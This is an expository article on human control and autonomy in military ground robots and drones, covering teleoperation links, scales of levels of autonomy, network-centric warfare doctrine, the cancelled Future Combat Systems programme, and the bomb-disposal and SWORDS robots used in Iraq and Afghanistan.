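# Human control and autonomy in military ground and aerial robots after network-centric warfare

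## Basic ideas about military robots, autonomy and networks

A military robot is a machine that does a job in war with no crew aboard. Ground robots are also called unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), and aerial robots are called drones or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). A distant person or the machine's own software may do the steering. Armies have had such machines for about a century. Jeffrey Caton's 2015 survey of autonomous weapons for the U.S. Army War College lists the American Kettering "Bug", an aerial torpedo of about 1917, two battalions of Soviet "Teletanks", and the Goliath, a remote-controlled miniature tank of which Germany built more than 7,500 during the Second World War. The British Wheelbarrow of 1972 was the first ground robot for bomb disposal.

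Around 2000, American planners wanted robots that could do more by themselves, and they wanted every robot to share a data network with everything else on the battlefield. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme was the most ambitious attempt at such a network. The two aims are compatible enough while the network works, but if it fails, a robot is useful only for what it can do on its own.

### Steering from a distance

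Teleoperation is continuous remote steering by a person who watches video from the machine. A radio, satellite or cable connection, called the control link, carries commands to the machine and video back to the operator. Teleoperation depends on this link for as long as the machine is moving.

Operating a robot remotely is slow even with a good link. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, recalls spending nearly forty minutes inching a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb on a 2013 mission in Afghanistan. None of the Talon's four cameras gave a clear view of the ground just ahead of its tracks. Every few metres he stopped, switched between the cameras and tried to picture the slope, while the rest of his team sat exposed. Often the link dropped because buildings or ditches came between operator and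 robot, which Rivero calls the most common cause of mission failure for his team. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

Terrain alone can break the radio link between a robot and its operator. An enemy can break it deliberately through electronic warfare, which is the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's links and navigation. Rivero reports that Ukrainian crews lose radio control because of their own side's electronic warfare as well as Russia's.

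When a robot's radio is jammed, its operator can use a fibre-optic cable or a satellite link instead, but both have drawbacks. A cable is immune to jamming, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that it limits how far the robot can go from its operator and that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. A satellite link reaches over hills, but Rivero found that terminals for Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second in Ukraine. This makes for poor video, in which an operator may struggle to see obstacles such as ditches.

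### Why driving is harder to automate than flying

If the communications link is the weak point, the obvious remedy is a machine that needs it less. This remedy is old for aircraft. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points and automatic return to base after a lost link as capabilities that engineers had already proved, but said the services used them too little.

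Flight is easier to automate than ground movement because the air has few obstacles. An aircraft at height needs data on its position, heading and next waypoint, and a small error in any of these rarely matters for the next few seconds. A ground vehicle has to assess the surface in front of it continuously, including whether a patch of grass is firm or the edge of a ditch, and whether wire will catch in its tracks. Most ground robots also run on wheels or tracks, which RAND attributes to mechanical simplicity, spare parts and cost. This makes them much more limited by terrain than a soldier, who can climb, jump and wade.

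RAND compares the task with that of Waymo's driverless taxis. Driving through London is still a huge problem for software, even though London has traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings, which a battlefield lacks. Designers can put the necessary computers on the robot, which makes each machine more expensive and complicated, or put them elsewhere and transmit the results by radio. The second option brings back the link that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary.

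Radio also works less well near the ground. A drone overhead usually has a clear line of sight to an antenna, while a robot half a metre high can lose contact with its operator when it goes behind a wall. Unlike an aeroplane, a confused ground vehicle can stop and wait, though this helps less if the enemy can see it. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that one Ukrainian officer said robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. He blamed both Russian drones and rough terrain, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the problem is driving. Better software would help more with the terrain than with the drones.

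### Loops and levels

Supervised autonomy falls between manual control and full autonomy. The machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can step in. Engineers worked out much of this for undersea work, where the water is murky and signals arrive late. One example is a late-1970s program that removed nuts from bolts with an experimental arm at MIT. The operator set the gripper on a nut and started the program. The computer gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the computer repeated the step. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator.

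Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if the machine needs the person's approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless the person stops it. Caton adds "out of the loop" for full autonomy, and treats all three as points on a spectrum of relationships between a system and its operator.

The best-known scale with finer steps has ten levels. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it. At level one the person does everything. At level two the computer offers a full set of options, at three a short list, and at four a single suggestion. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at six it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level seven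 it acts and then always reports to the person, at eight it reports only if asked, and at nine only if its program calls for it. At level ten it decides and acts without regard to the person.

In-the-loop control corresponds roughly to level five, and on-the-loop control roughly to level six. The difference matters when the operator is distracted, because a level-five system then takes no action, while a level-six system goes ahead.

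Parasuraman and colleagues also changed what the scale measures. They divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. A machine might then have a high level for gathering information and a low one for choosing an action. They argued that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. An operator whose software finds possible targets mainly judges alarms instead of scanning the video, which requires a different skill and can lead to different errors.

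### The objection of 2012

By 2012 the American services had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy", and the Defense Science Board told them to stop. The Board defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a "particular action" of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. On this view, autonomy belongs to individual functions, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a whole vehicle is.

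The Board thought that levels of autonomy draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. It also thought they imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades, each harder to reach than the last, and that a vehicle runs at one level for an entire mission. In practice, several functions run at once, some with a person in the loop and some without, and the division changes from one phase to the next. In the Board's view, treating the levels as a series of development goals had produced brittle machines that needed extra people to cover the gaps.

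The Board mostly criticized how people had used the scale. It wrote that Sheridan meant the levels to describe the state of a system at a given moment, but others had turned them into a roadmap. The 2000 model, which has a separate level for each stage, avoids much of this criticism, though it gives little guidance on how the division of work should shift during a mission.

Caton gives an example of the confusion that comes from labelling whole machines as autonomous or not. The Pentagon had a rule that an aircraft could not be both autonomous and under remote control. That rule gives no sensible way to classify an aircraft that flies on autopilot while an operator aims its camera by hand. Listing the functions separately avoids the problem, because software controls the flying and a person controls the camera.

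Ukrainian industry has since come to much the same view through building these systems. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington research institute, reports that Ukrainian firms sell software as separate modules. Each module is a compact chip, sometimes with a camera, that handles a function such as recognising targets, navigating or making the last approach to a target. The same software can go into a small attack drone, a long-range one or a gun turret on a ground robot. Some functions have advanced further than others. Halldale's *Ukraine advances AI-driven autonomous systems*, a trade summary of that research, reported that Ukrainian companies had still largely not explored autonomous navigation for ground systems.

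### One mission, split by function

Suppose a unit sends an armed ground robot to a line of trees a kilometre away. The robot has to get there, look for enemy soldiers, fire if justified, and come back. The table divides the mission into five functions and shows who or what usually controls each one under three arrangements.

| Function | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
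| Driving: keeping out of ditches and off rubble | Operator, by video | Software; operator can take over | Software |
| Navigating: knowing the position, choosing the route | Operator, by map and video | Operator sets points on the map; software finds the way between them | Software, given only a destination or area |
| Detecting: finding people and vehicles | Operator, by video | Software marks candidates; operator checks them | Software |
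| Deciding to fire | Operator | Operator approves each shot (in the loop) or can stop it (on the loop) | Software, within limits people set beforehand |
| Withdrawing | Operator | Software starts back on an order or a preset signal; operator can overrule | Software |

Hardly any real machine fits entirely in one column. The ground robots that RAND describes in 2026 belong mostly in the first column because a person still drives them, but some have software that highlights enemy positions, which puts their detection in the second. A designer could also let software handle driving and withdrawing while a person alone decides whether to fire. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 likewise defines an autonomous weapon by its role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how it moves.

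If the control link fails when the robot is halfway to the trees, a teleoperated robot is stuck unless it can return home automatically. A fully autonomous robot carries on, which may be good or bad. For robots in the middle column, the outcome depends on the operator's role. If the operator was in the loop, no approval can arrive and the gun doesn't fire. If the operator was on the loop, no veto can arrive, so the weapon becomes unsupervised unless its software is designed to hold fire when the link drops. A human's ability to step in therefore depends on the radio as much as on the software.

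### The theory of network-centric warfare

American doctrine in those years put great faith in networks. Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) argued in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, that military thinking should shift its focus from the platform (the ship, tank or aircraft) to the network that joins platforms. Arthur Cebrowski was a vice admiral and John Garstka a technical adviser to the Joint Staff. They based much of their argument on American business, where information technology and new ways of organising had changed each other.

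The fullest official version came in January 2005, in the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. Cebrowski by then directed that office, which the Pentagon had charged with remaking the forces. The booklet sets out the theory as a chain:

1. A force with robust networks shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives units a common awareness of the situation.
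3. Common awareness lets units work together and coordinate themselves, and it speeds up command.
4. These in turn greatly increase the effectiveness of the mission.

The third link matters most. In the older arrangement, when a scout spots an enemy column, the report goes up to a headquarters, where officers decide what to do and send an order down to an artillery battery or a neighbouring company. In a networked force, the battery and the company see the report when headquarters does. They also know what the commander is trying to achieve, so whichever is best placed can act at once. The booklet calls this self-synchronization, in which low-level forces, meaning people rather than robots, "operate nearly autonomously" and give themselves new tasks. Cebrowski thought this suited war better than control from above. In GCN's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998), he argues that such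 large and complex operations organise best from the bottom up, while commanders tend to impose their synchronization from the top.

Robots fit the theory of network-centric warfare well because they can observe places where nobody wants to send a soldier and share what they find with everyone on the network. Even a drone or ground robot with very little autonomy can therefore add to the shared picture of the battlefield.

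The booklet calls its chain a working hypothesis and finds support for it in the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. That support is weaker than it appears, because the office was promoting the idea it was assessing and neither opponent could do much to American networks. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about robots in 2012, noting that most experience with them had come in benign conditions, where nobody challenged American control of the air.

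### The critics, and the reply

Some critics rejected the premises. Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps answered the 1998 article in the same magazine with *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a title that sums up his reply. He read the article as promising total dominance to whoever had the better information systems, and as basing that promise on studies of companies.

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, accept that the network works but worry about who will use it. Western armies profess mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. But a network that lets a sergeant see the whole battle also lets a distant general watch the sergeant. The commander who should be a coach, they write, may turn into a chess player moving pawns. This would be the opposite of the bottom-up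 approach Cebrowski hoped for. The technology allows either outcome, and much depends on the habits of the people using it.

A force that draws its strength from its links gives the enemy something to attack. This is a simpler objection, and the one that matters most for robots. The Office of Force Transformation, which defended the theory, expected terrorist organisations to study American networks for weaknesses and plan to exploit them. Its answer was to make the contest over information the first fight of any war, by protecting one's own systems, denying the enemy the use of theirs, and building secure, defensible networks. This is a fair statement of what the theory requires, but as a reply to the objection it relies on the United States winning that first fight and continuing to win it for as long as the war lasted.

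The objection is much stronger against the robots in a networked force than against its soldiers. A company of soldiers that loses its network still knows the commander's purpose and can act on it, though more slowly and with a worse picture of the situation. Mission command was always meant to make this possible. A teleoperated robot cannot act on that purpose by itself, and without the link it cannot even drive.

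Rivero has had robots stop responding to him, but he still concludes that they need more networking. He proposes that ground robots work in groups with small drones, which would guide them and widen their view from above, and with other robots carrying jammers and air defence. Ukrainian crews already switch between satellite, radio, cable and airborne relays according to range, terrain and jamming. A second path helps when the first fails for a local reason, such as a wall that blocks a ground radio but not a relay drone above it. It helps less against a capable jammer, because the relay also uses radio, and Rivero reports that crews with all these options still struggle to keep a reliable link.

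## Future Combat Systems and robots designed as parts of a network

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the US Army's attempt to build a networked force all at once. The Army planned to equip whole brigades, each of a few thousand soldiers, with new armoured vehicles, robots, drones, sensors and missiles, all designed together and connected by a wireless network. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a study the Army ordered after the programme ended, describes FCS as the largest and most ambitious acquisition the service had ever planned. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009, before any brigade had received the full set.

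### Origins

In 1999 NATO fought a 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The US Army was slow to deploy to neighbouring Albania and never sent a unit into combat. That October its new Chief of Staff, General Eric Shinseki, promised a force that could put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours and five divisions in 30 days. The M1 Abrams tank, at more than 60 tons, was far too heavy for that timetable. The new vehicles would have to fit inside a C-130, a medium transport aircraft, which limited their weight to about 20 tons.

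Army planners had already imagined such a force in wargames, but for around 2025, while Shinseki wanted it by about 2010. RAND points out that a distant date carries a high risk that the force will suit the wrong war and a low risk that the technology will not be ready. Choosing an earlier date sharply raised the technical risk, yet the Army did not adjust the concept to the needs of the nearer future.

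The Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, first planned to begin full development of Future Combat Systems in 2006, but in the autumn of 2001 the Army moved the date to 2003. Boeing, with the contractor SAIC, became the "lead systems integrator", which helps the government define the system and chooses most of the other suppliers. Development began in May 2003.

### The planned machines

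The full plan had 18 kinds of system. Eight were crewed vehicles on a common chassis, including a tank replacement, an infantry carrier and a self-propelled cannon. The other ten had no crew, and some came in several versions.

| System | Intended job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle | Portable robot to look inside buildings, tunnels and sewers | Still in early production in 2012 |
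| MULE, transport and countermine versions | Carry an infantry squad's equipment; find and clear mines | Army ended both after 2009 |
| Armed Robotic Vehicle, light version | Support infantry with a gun and anti-tank missiles, on the MULE chassis | Army ended it in 2011 |
| Armed Robotic Vehicle, heavy assault and reconnaissance versions | Fight, or scout for targets, ahead of crewed vehicles | Returned to research in 2007 |
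| Class I drone | Let a platoon see over the next hill or building | Cancelled during early production |
| Class II drone | Scout for a company and mark targets for its guided munitions | Dropped in 2007 |
| Class III drone | Scout for a battalion | Dropped in 2007 |
| Class IV drone | Unmanned helicopter to watch over a brigade's whole area | Army dropped it after 2009 |
| Unattended ground sensors | Detect movement in open country or inside buildings | Cancelled during early production |
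| Non-Line of Sight Launch System | Box of missiles to fire at targets that other machines had found | Army dropped it after 2009 |
| Intelligent Munitions System | Ground munitions under an operator's control over the network | Became a separate programme in 2007 |

These machines relied on each other, which made it hard to remove any of them. When the Army dropped the Class II drone in 2007, the job of marking targets passed to the smaller Class I. The Class I then needed more fuel, which made it heavier for the soldier carrying it. The cut also hampered the countermine MULE, which could travel at only six kilometres per hour while scanning for mines. Its designers had counted on a Class II drone to fly ahead and send back what it saw.

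### Information in place of armour

A 20-ton vehicle can't carry the armour of a 60-ton tank. The Army answered that it wouldn't need to, because the crew would learn from the network where the enemy was before the enemy could shoot. "See first, decide first, engage first" was a favourite saying at the Army's training and doctrine command. Robots and drones were important to this plan because they could go ahead of the crewed vehicles and find the enemy without risking a soldier.

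In *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the protection as a series of layers. The crew would first try to detect the enemy and avoid being shot at. If the enemy fired anyway, an "active protection" system on the vehicle would destroy the incoming rocket or missile in flight. Armour would protect against whatever got through. All three layers depended on immature technology, and the armour that the Army hoped would meet its full requirements was still years away.

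The concept assumed near-perfect intelligence, though former officials were right to tell RAND that it never assumed perfect intelligence. The 2002 operating plan called for a live picture with "no appreciable difference" between what the commander saw on the screen and what was happening on the ground. A reviewer from the Defense Intelligence Agency objected in 2005 that such reliance on information created "an insatiable and unrealistic requirement for extremely detailed real-time intelligence". The reviewer mainly complained that the Army assumed sensors able to find tanks would also find insurgents living among civilians.

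The trade also made the crews' survival depend on the network. An FCS vehicle that lost its radio would have lost much of its first layer of protection, whereas a tank would still have its armour. Congress told the Pentagon to determine how far the vehicles' chances of survival would fall as communications got worse, and how well the network could withstand jamming. In early 2009 GAO expected any answers to rest mostly on analysis and simulation, because the network was at such an early stage.

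The vehicles also became heavier. Transport specialists had warned several times before development began that a vehicle near the C-130's weight limit would leave the aircraft with little range, and possibly none from hot or high airfields such as those in Afghanistan. The Army still set the vehicles' weight limit at 19 tons. By April 2003 the contractors' estimates started at 22.5 tons, even with the vehicles partly dismantled for the flight.

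### Radios, software and driving

FCS was to use radios from two programmes, the Joint Tactical Radio System and a longer-range network called WIN-T. The radios would form a mobile ad hoc network, in which each radio relays messages for its neighbours and the routes change as vehicles move. Such a network needs no fixed masts, but relaying uses capacity because a message that needs five hops is transmitted five times. The radios must also keep exchanging signals to track which others are in range. Performance therefore falls as the network grows. GAO reported that the Army had tested the network with only 30 radios, while a brigade might need as many as 5,000.

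As early as 2005, Route Fifty's *GAO says Future Combat Systems pillars are on shaky ground* reported that auditors thought the main communications programmes would probably miss both their technical goals and the accelerated schedule. Part of the trouble was organisational. FCS specified the distances at which its unmanned vehicles had to communicate, but the requirements for their radios gave no explicit range. RAND found that for several years engineers on the two radio programmes could not talk to their FCS colleagues, because their managers worried that news of technical problems would get out. By late 2008 Army officials thought the radios and their networking software would not fully meet FCS needs until about 2017 or 2018, and then only with more money and complete success in development.

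By 2009 the Army expected the network and vehicles to need more than 100 million lines of code, over three times its 2003 estimate. It had capped software spending at about $2.6 billion, so it kept postponing functions to later versions.

Autonomous driving could have reduced the load on the network, because a robot that drives itself doesn't have to send continuous video. The larger FCS robots were to share a navigation package of sensors and software that would let them follow a route or a leading vehicle and avoid obstacles. But where the software couldn't handle the terrain, a person would have to take over using a video feed, which would require more radio capacity. The Army was therefore relying on both autonomous navigation and the radio network while neither was finished, and a shortfall in one would increase the demands on the other.

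By early 2009 the Army had demonstrated basic functions of the robots and drones and had passed data between some of the machines. GAO found that the Army had not yet attempted anything close to a field test of the whole concept.

### The control-unit experiment of December 2003

A network of robots also needs a shared communication standard. In the early 2000s, a ground robot usually came with its maker's own controller, which could not operate other makers' robots. A unit with three kinds of robot might have to carry three controllers and train people on each.

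The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) was a standard meant to let robots and control stations from different companies work together. It defined a common set of messages, so that a command to move or a report of position had the same form whichever company built the robot. Such a standard saves more work as the number of kinds of machine grows. For six kinds of robot and six kinds of control station, engineers might have to build 36 separate connections, one for each pairing, whereas with a standard they only have to adapt each of the 12 kinds of machine once.

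In December 2003 the SPAWAR Systems Center, a Navy laboratory in San Diego, tested networked control of ground robots with four other defence organisations and four from industry. *Unmanned Systems Network-Centric Operations* (Nguyen, Samuel and colleagues, 2005) describes the test, which used six kinds of robot, including iRobot's PackBot and Remotec's Andros, a bomb-disposal machine. Each robot registered with every control station on the network. Every station showed the status of all the robots, and an operator at any station could take over and drive any robot.

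This was an advance on one controller per robot, and FCS was among the programmes the laboratory had in mind for its work on shared control. It is hard to tell how well it worked, because the slides by Nguyen and colleagues list what the stations could do but give no figures for delays or failed handovers. A message standard also does not ensure that messages arrive. In another of the laboratory's experiments, Navy reservists in San Diego controlled patrol robots at an Army depot in Nevada more than 470 miles away, but they used a leased land line and faced no enemy interference.

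If shared control lets any station take over any robot, someone also has to decide who has the authority to do so, and when. This decision matters much more for an armed robot than for one with only a camera.

### Congress's goal of one-third by 2015

While the Army was planning FCS, Congress set a goal in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001 that one-third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The act set a similar goal for deep-strike aircraft by 2010. It referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" and did not specify how much the machines should do by themselves, so the services could have met the target with teleoperated ones.

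FCS was the Army's most obvious way to meet the ground target, and its armed robots were the part that most clearly counted as combat vehicles. In 2007 the Army sent the two heavy versions back to its research laboratories. RAND says this removed most of the programme's robotic assault and reconnaissance capability. The light version lasted until 2011. By 2015 the Army had many small robots for bomb disposal and scouting, but no unmanned combat vehicle in regular service.

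Congress remained interested, and in the act for fiscal 2007 it told the Pentagon to write a policy that included a preference for unmanned systems when buying new equipment (Carreno, Galdorisi and colleagues, 2010, *Autonomous Systems*). Such a preference can change what the services ask for, but it couldn't give robots the ability to drive across country.

### Cost, schedule and readiness

The Army changed the plan substantially twice. In 2004 it restored systems it had put off a year earlier for lack of money and added "spin-outs", early deliveries of FCS equipment to units already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2007 it cut the list again. The table gives RAND's figures for each version, in 2003 dollars.

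| Plan | Systems | Estimated cost | First operational unit | Last brigade equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | $77.8 billion | December 2010 | about 2017 |
| 2005 | 18 | $120.2 billion | December 2014 | about 2023 |
| 2007 | 14 | $113.2 billion | August 2015 | 2028 |

The programme office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the 2005 cost increase to the Army's own decisions, above all the decision to put more systems in each brigade. The 2007 figures are harder to defend, because the Army gave up four kinds of system and saved only about $7 billion. Slower production and larger orders of some remaining machines offset much of the saving. According to GAO, whose totals include expected inflation, the overall cost rose from $92 billion to $159 billion, which would equip only a third of the active Army.

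Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of readiness levels. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. At level 7, it has the form and function of the finished product and has worked in a realistic environment. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 before development began. When FCS started in 2003, an independent team found only 7 of its 31 critical technologies at level 6. By January 2009, the Army had revised the list to 44 technologies and rated 40 of them at level 6 or higher. Only three had reached level 7, and outside reviewers had yet to confirm 13 of the ratings.

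By then the Army had spent about 60 percent of its development money, with the most expensive work still ahead. As early as 2006 GAO had complained that the programme lacked knowledge it should have had before development started.

### Why it failed

On 6 April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the FCS vehicles, and the programme was formally cancelled in June. Gates said that vehicles with less armour and more information did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to the contractor's fees and to the plan's lack of a role for the heavily armoured trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. RAND lists the main reasons given in his speech, and none of them concerned the robots.

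Immature technology is the easiest explanation to document, and it accounts for much of the delay. The Army began development before it knew whether the radios, armour or software would work, so it had to find out while designing everything that depended on them.

Changing requirements also damaged the program, though many of the changes resulted from the same haste. Officials had not set firm values for some requirements because nobody yet knew what was possible, and engineers were still waiting for final values more than two years later. RAND adds that some requirements changed too little. The C-130 limit shaped the whole design for years after specialists had shown it made little sense, partly because Shinseki had promised it so publicly.

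The third explanation is that the Army planned for the wrong kind of war. Its wargames in the late 1990s mostly pitted American forces against large conventional armies, and RAND found that officers came to treat the games as proof of ideas, when games could only be used to explore them. The planners' 2002 operating plan did predict guerrilla enemies who would hide among civilians and attack from close range, which is roughly what happened in Iraq. But the planners assumed that a force able to beat a modern army could also handle what they saw as easier fights.

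This seems the strongest reason for the cancellation, because better technology would have solved only part of the problem. A faster radio is no help against a buried bomb that no sensor has detected. RAND concludes from Iraq and Afghanistan that no achievable level of tactical intelligence could replace physical protection. Relying on intelligence in place of some of that protection might have worked better against tanks in open country, but the program was cancelled before the Army could test this.

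RAND's overall verdict is more favourable. It concludes that the Army's intent was largely correct but the execution faced too many challenges. Some sympathy for the original idea is to be expected, since the study was for the Army and drew heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the programme. It makes a stronger case for designing a brigade's equipment together than for giving up armour in exchange for information.

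### What survived

The Army had spent roughly $14 billion on FCS by the time it was cancelled. It moved the most advanced pieces into a smaller programme for infantry brigades, which included the small ground robot, the Class I drone, the unattended sensors, the missile box and a kit to connect vehicles to the network. Most of these were soon cancelled too, although later Pentagon programmes again aimed to connect every sensor to every weapon.

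Of the robots and drones in that smaller programme, only the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle was still in production when RAND published its study in 2012. GAO found that it worked for at most 5.4 hours on a set of batteries, short of the required six. Its motor lubricant also broke down in extreme cold storage. But a soldier could carry it to a building and steer it from nearby, so it could be useful without 5,000 working radios or a drone flying ahead. It also resembled machines that soldiers already trusted. By October 2008, according to Pentagon figures that Carreno and colleagues cite, ground robots had carried out more than 30,000 missions in Iraq and Afghanistan, while FCS was still testing prototypes.

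## Bomb-disposal robots and the armed SWORDS robot in Iraq and Afghanistan

While the Army was designing Future Combat Systems, insurgents in Iraq created a demand for ground robots that it had not planned for. Their most effective weapon was the roadside bomb, which the military calls an improvised explosive device (IED). According to Brookings' *Robots at War*, insurgents were carrying out about 2,500 roadside-bomb attacks a month by 2006, and these had become the leading cause of American casualties. A bomb-disposal team could expect more than 600 calls in one tour.

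On each bomb-disposal call, somebody had to look at the suspicious object up close. American forces had hardly any robots for this when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Singer's (2009) article on robots and military doctrine, *Wired for War?*, counts none in tactical use during the invasion. The military therefore bought machines that already existed. Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced* traces iRobot's PackBot to a 1998 DARPA project. Foster-Miller's TALON had moved live grenades in Bosnia in 2000.

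The Army normally writes a formal requirement, pays for development and tests the result, which takes years. Urgent requests from commanders at war let buyers skip much of this process. Most of the robots then in the field had arrived through such rapid purchases, according to the *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011) of the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which bought ground robots for the Army and Marine Corps.

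### PackBot and TALON

Both robots run on tracks and carry a jointed arm with a gripper. The table gives the project office's 2011 figures for three versions, converted to metric units.

| | PackBot 500 | PackBot 510 (lighter scouting version) | TALON IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 69 × 51 cm | 69 × 51 cm | 86 × 57 cm |
| Weight of robot | 31 kg | 24 kg | 76 kg |
| Weight of controller | 19 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg |
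| Lift with arm extended / close in | 4.5 / 14 kg | 2 / 7 kg | 2 / 7 kg |
| Top speed | 9 km/h | 9 km/h | 8 km/h |
| Running time | 3–4 hours | 3–4 hours | 4.5 hours |

The PackBot 500's arm reaches two metres. Its colour camera magnifies up to 26 times optically and up to 312 times with digital enlargement. Short rotating arms called "flippers" help the robot climb stairs and rubble. The operator works from a portable computer with a screen and hand controls. Commercial radios carry the video, because live pictures need a high data rate and a short delay, and both robots can trail a fibre-optic cable when radio is unusable. An earlier TALON, the IIIB, had four cameras, night vision and a microphone, and gave its operator readings of the ground's slope and the arm's direction.

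A typical bomb-disposal task went roughly as follows:

1. The team stops well short of the object. A large bomb can kill someone 50 yards away, and its fragments can injure people as far off as half a mile.
2. One soldier drives the robot towards the object by video. Some armoured vehicles had an outside antenna for this, so the operator could stay inside.
3. Near the object, the operator stops the robot, raises the camera and looks for wires or other signs of a bomb. Some PackBots also carried a sensor called Fido that detects traces of explosive.
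4. If the object is a bomb, the operator may uncover it with the gripper or place a small charge beside it. One kind of charge drives water into the bomb to break it apart.
5. The operator backs the robot away, sets off the charge and drives the robot in again to check what is left.

The operator steers the robot throughout and decides whether the object is dangerous and what to do about it. The Heritage Foundation, a Washington research institute, wrote during the Iraq war that a person had to direct every move of the robots then in use.

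### Why teleoperation was enough

Bomb disposal is slow work even for a person. An operator trying to tell a detonator wire from rubbish wants a steady picture and gains little from a robot that can drive itself quickly.

Operators also had to stay close to their robots. A PackBot with the Fido sensor could go about 1,000 feet from its controller, according to the U.S. Army's *How many robots does it take?*. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper by an Army lieutenant colonel, explains that concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signal so much that in a town the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards. It adds that satellite control from the United States would have delayed the video by about a quarter of a second and the operator's command by another quarter. A robot moving at three feet per second covers 18 inches in that time, so it could hit a bomb around a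 corner before the order to stop arrived.

Waiting usually did little harm, because the bomb stayed where it was and the robot could stop. It could still endanger the team, as Rivero's mission in the ravine showed. *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* (Trevino, 2007), an Army news story, quotes a Marine officer who said that insurgents often lay in wait and shot at the robot. But a slow robot was an easy choice, because the alternative was to send a person to the bomb.

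Each robot needed its own operator. This hardly mattered in bomb disposal, because the team had to assign someone to examine the device anyway. It would matter much more to an army that hoped to replace soldiers with robots, and Shay points out that such an army might need extra people for repairs.

Some manufacturers thought the military was asking for too little autonomy. iRobot executives told Singer that the military still saw robots as remote-controlled cars and ignored how much they could do by themselves. The executives had an interest in selling more advanced models, but their complaint has some merit for jobs such as searching a large building, where the operator may lose radio contact with the robot.

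### Numbers and repairs

The first requirement, in 2004, was for 162 robots. Trevino reports that the military had more than 4,000 by June 2007. Heritage puts the price of a PackBot at $80,000 to $150,000. Buying thousands was therefore expensive, but each robot cost far less than a large drone.

Later totals are harder to reconcile. Singer counts more than 12,000 robots in the whole American inventory at the end of 2008, while Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* puts about 12,000 in Iraq alone. Shay, using a 2009 Pentagon document, says the military had sent at least 6,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan. The U.S. Army's *Smarter ground robots partnering with Soldiers* later gave a figure of more than 7,000 deployed overseas. The Brookings figure for Iraq therefore looks too high and probably describes the whole inventory.

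Counts of the robots' work also measure different things. Heritage cites press reports that robots had made safe or exploded more than 1,000 bombs by the end of 2005. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* says ground robots had responded to over 11,000 "IED situations" by October 2006. A response could end with the discovery that the object was harmless, so the second figure is not a count of bombs destroyed.

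Heat, sand and bombs often broke the robots. In September 2005 a repair shop in Baghdad was handling about 50 repairs a week, up from 20 to 30 that spring, according to StrategyPage's *The Four Hour Robot Repair Guarantee* (2005). If technicians couldn't fix a robot in four hours, the unit left with another one. Trevino describes technicians building working robots from the parts of several wrecks, and the shop's manager said they could rebuild a robot as long as they had its serial plate.

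Hiatt (2010) reports in *Joint Robotics Repair Detachment keeps robots mission ready* that the detachment in Iraq had repaired or upgraded more than 1,800 robots since April 2009. This figure includes repairs for ordinary wear, so it isn't the number of robots that bombs destroyed.

### SWORDS

TALON's success led Foster-Miller to build an armed version, SWORDS, which carried an M249 light machine gun that a soldier controlled through a terminal. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported in January 2005 that the Army was preparing to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq that spring. The Army eventually sent three, in the summer of 2007.

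SWORDS, like the bomb-disposal robots, came from an urgent request. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a report for the trade magazine *National Defense*, Magnuson wrote that Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive for ground combat systems, said the request had rushed development at the expense of thorough engineering. SWORDS received a safety certification in 2006 but still needed commanders' approval for each kind of mission. Senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending it on combat missions.

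The 3rd Infantry Division used its three robots for surveillance and guard duty, in fixed positions behind sandbags. Shay quotes a project office statement that the division had not used the gun in combat. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, asked why the Army didn't simply put the gun on a tripod if the robot wasn't allowed to move.

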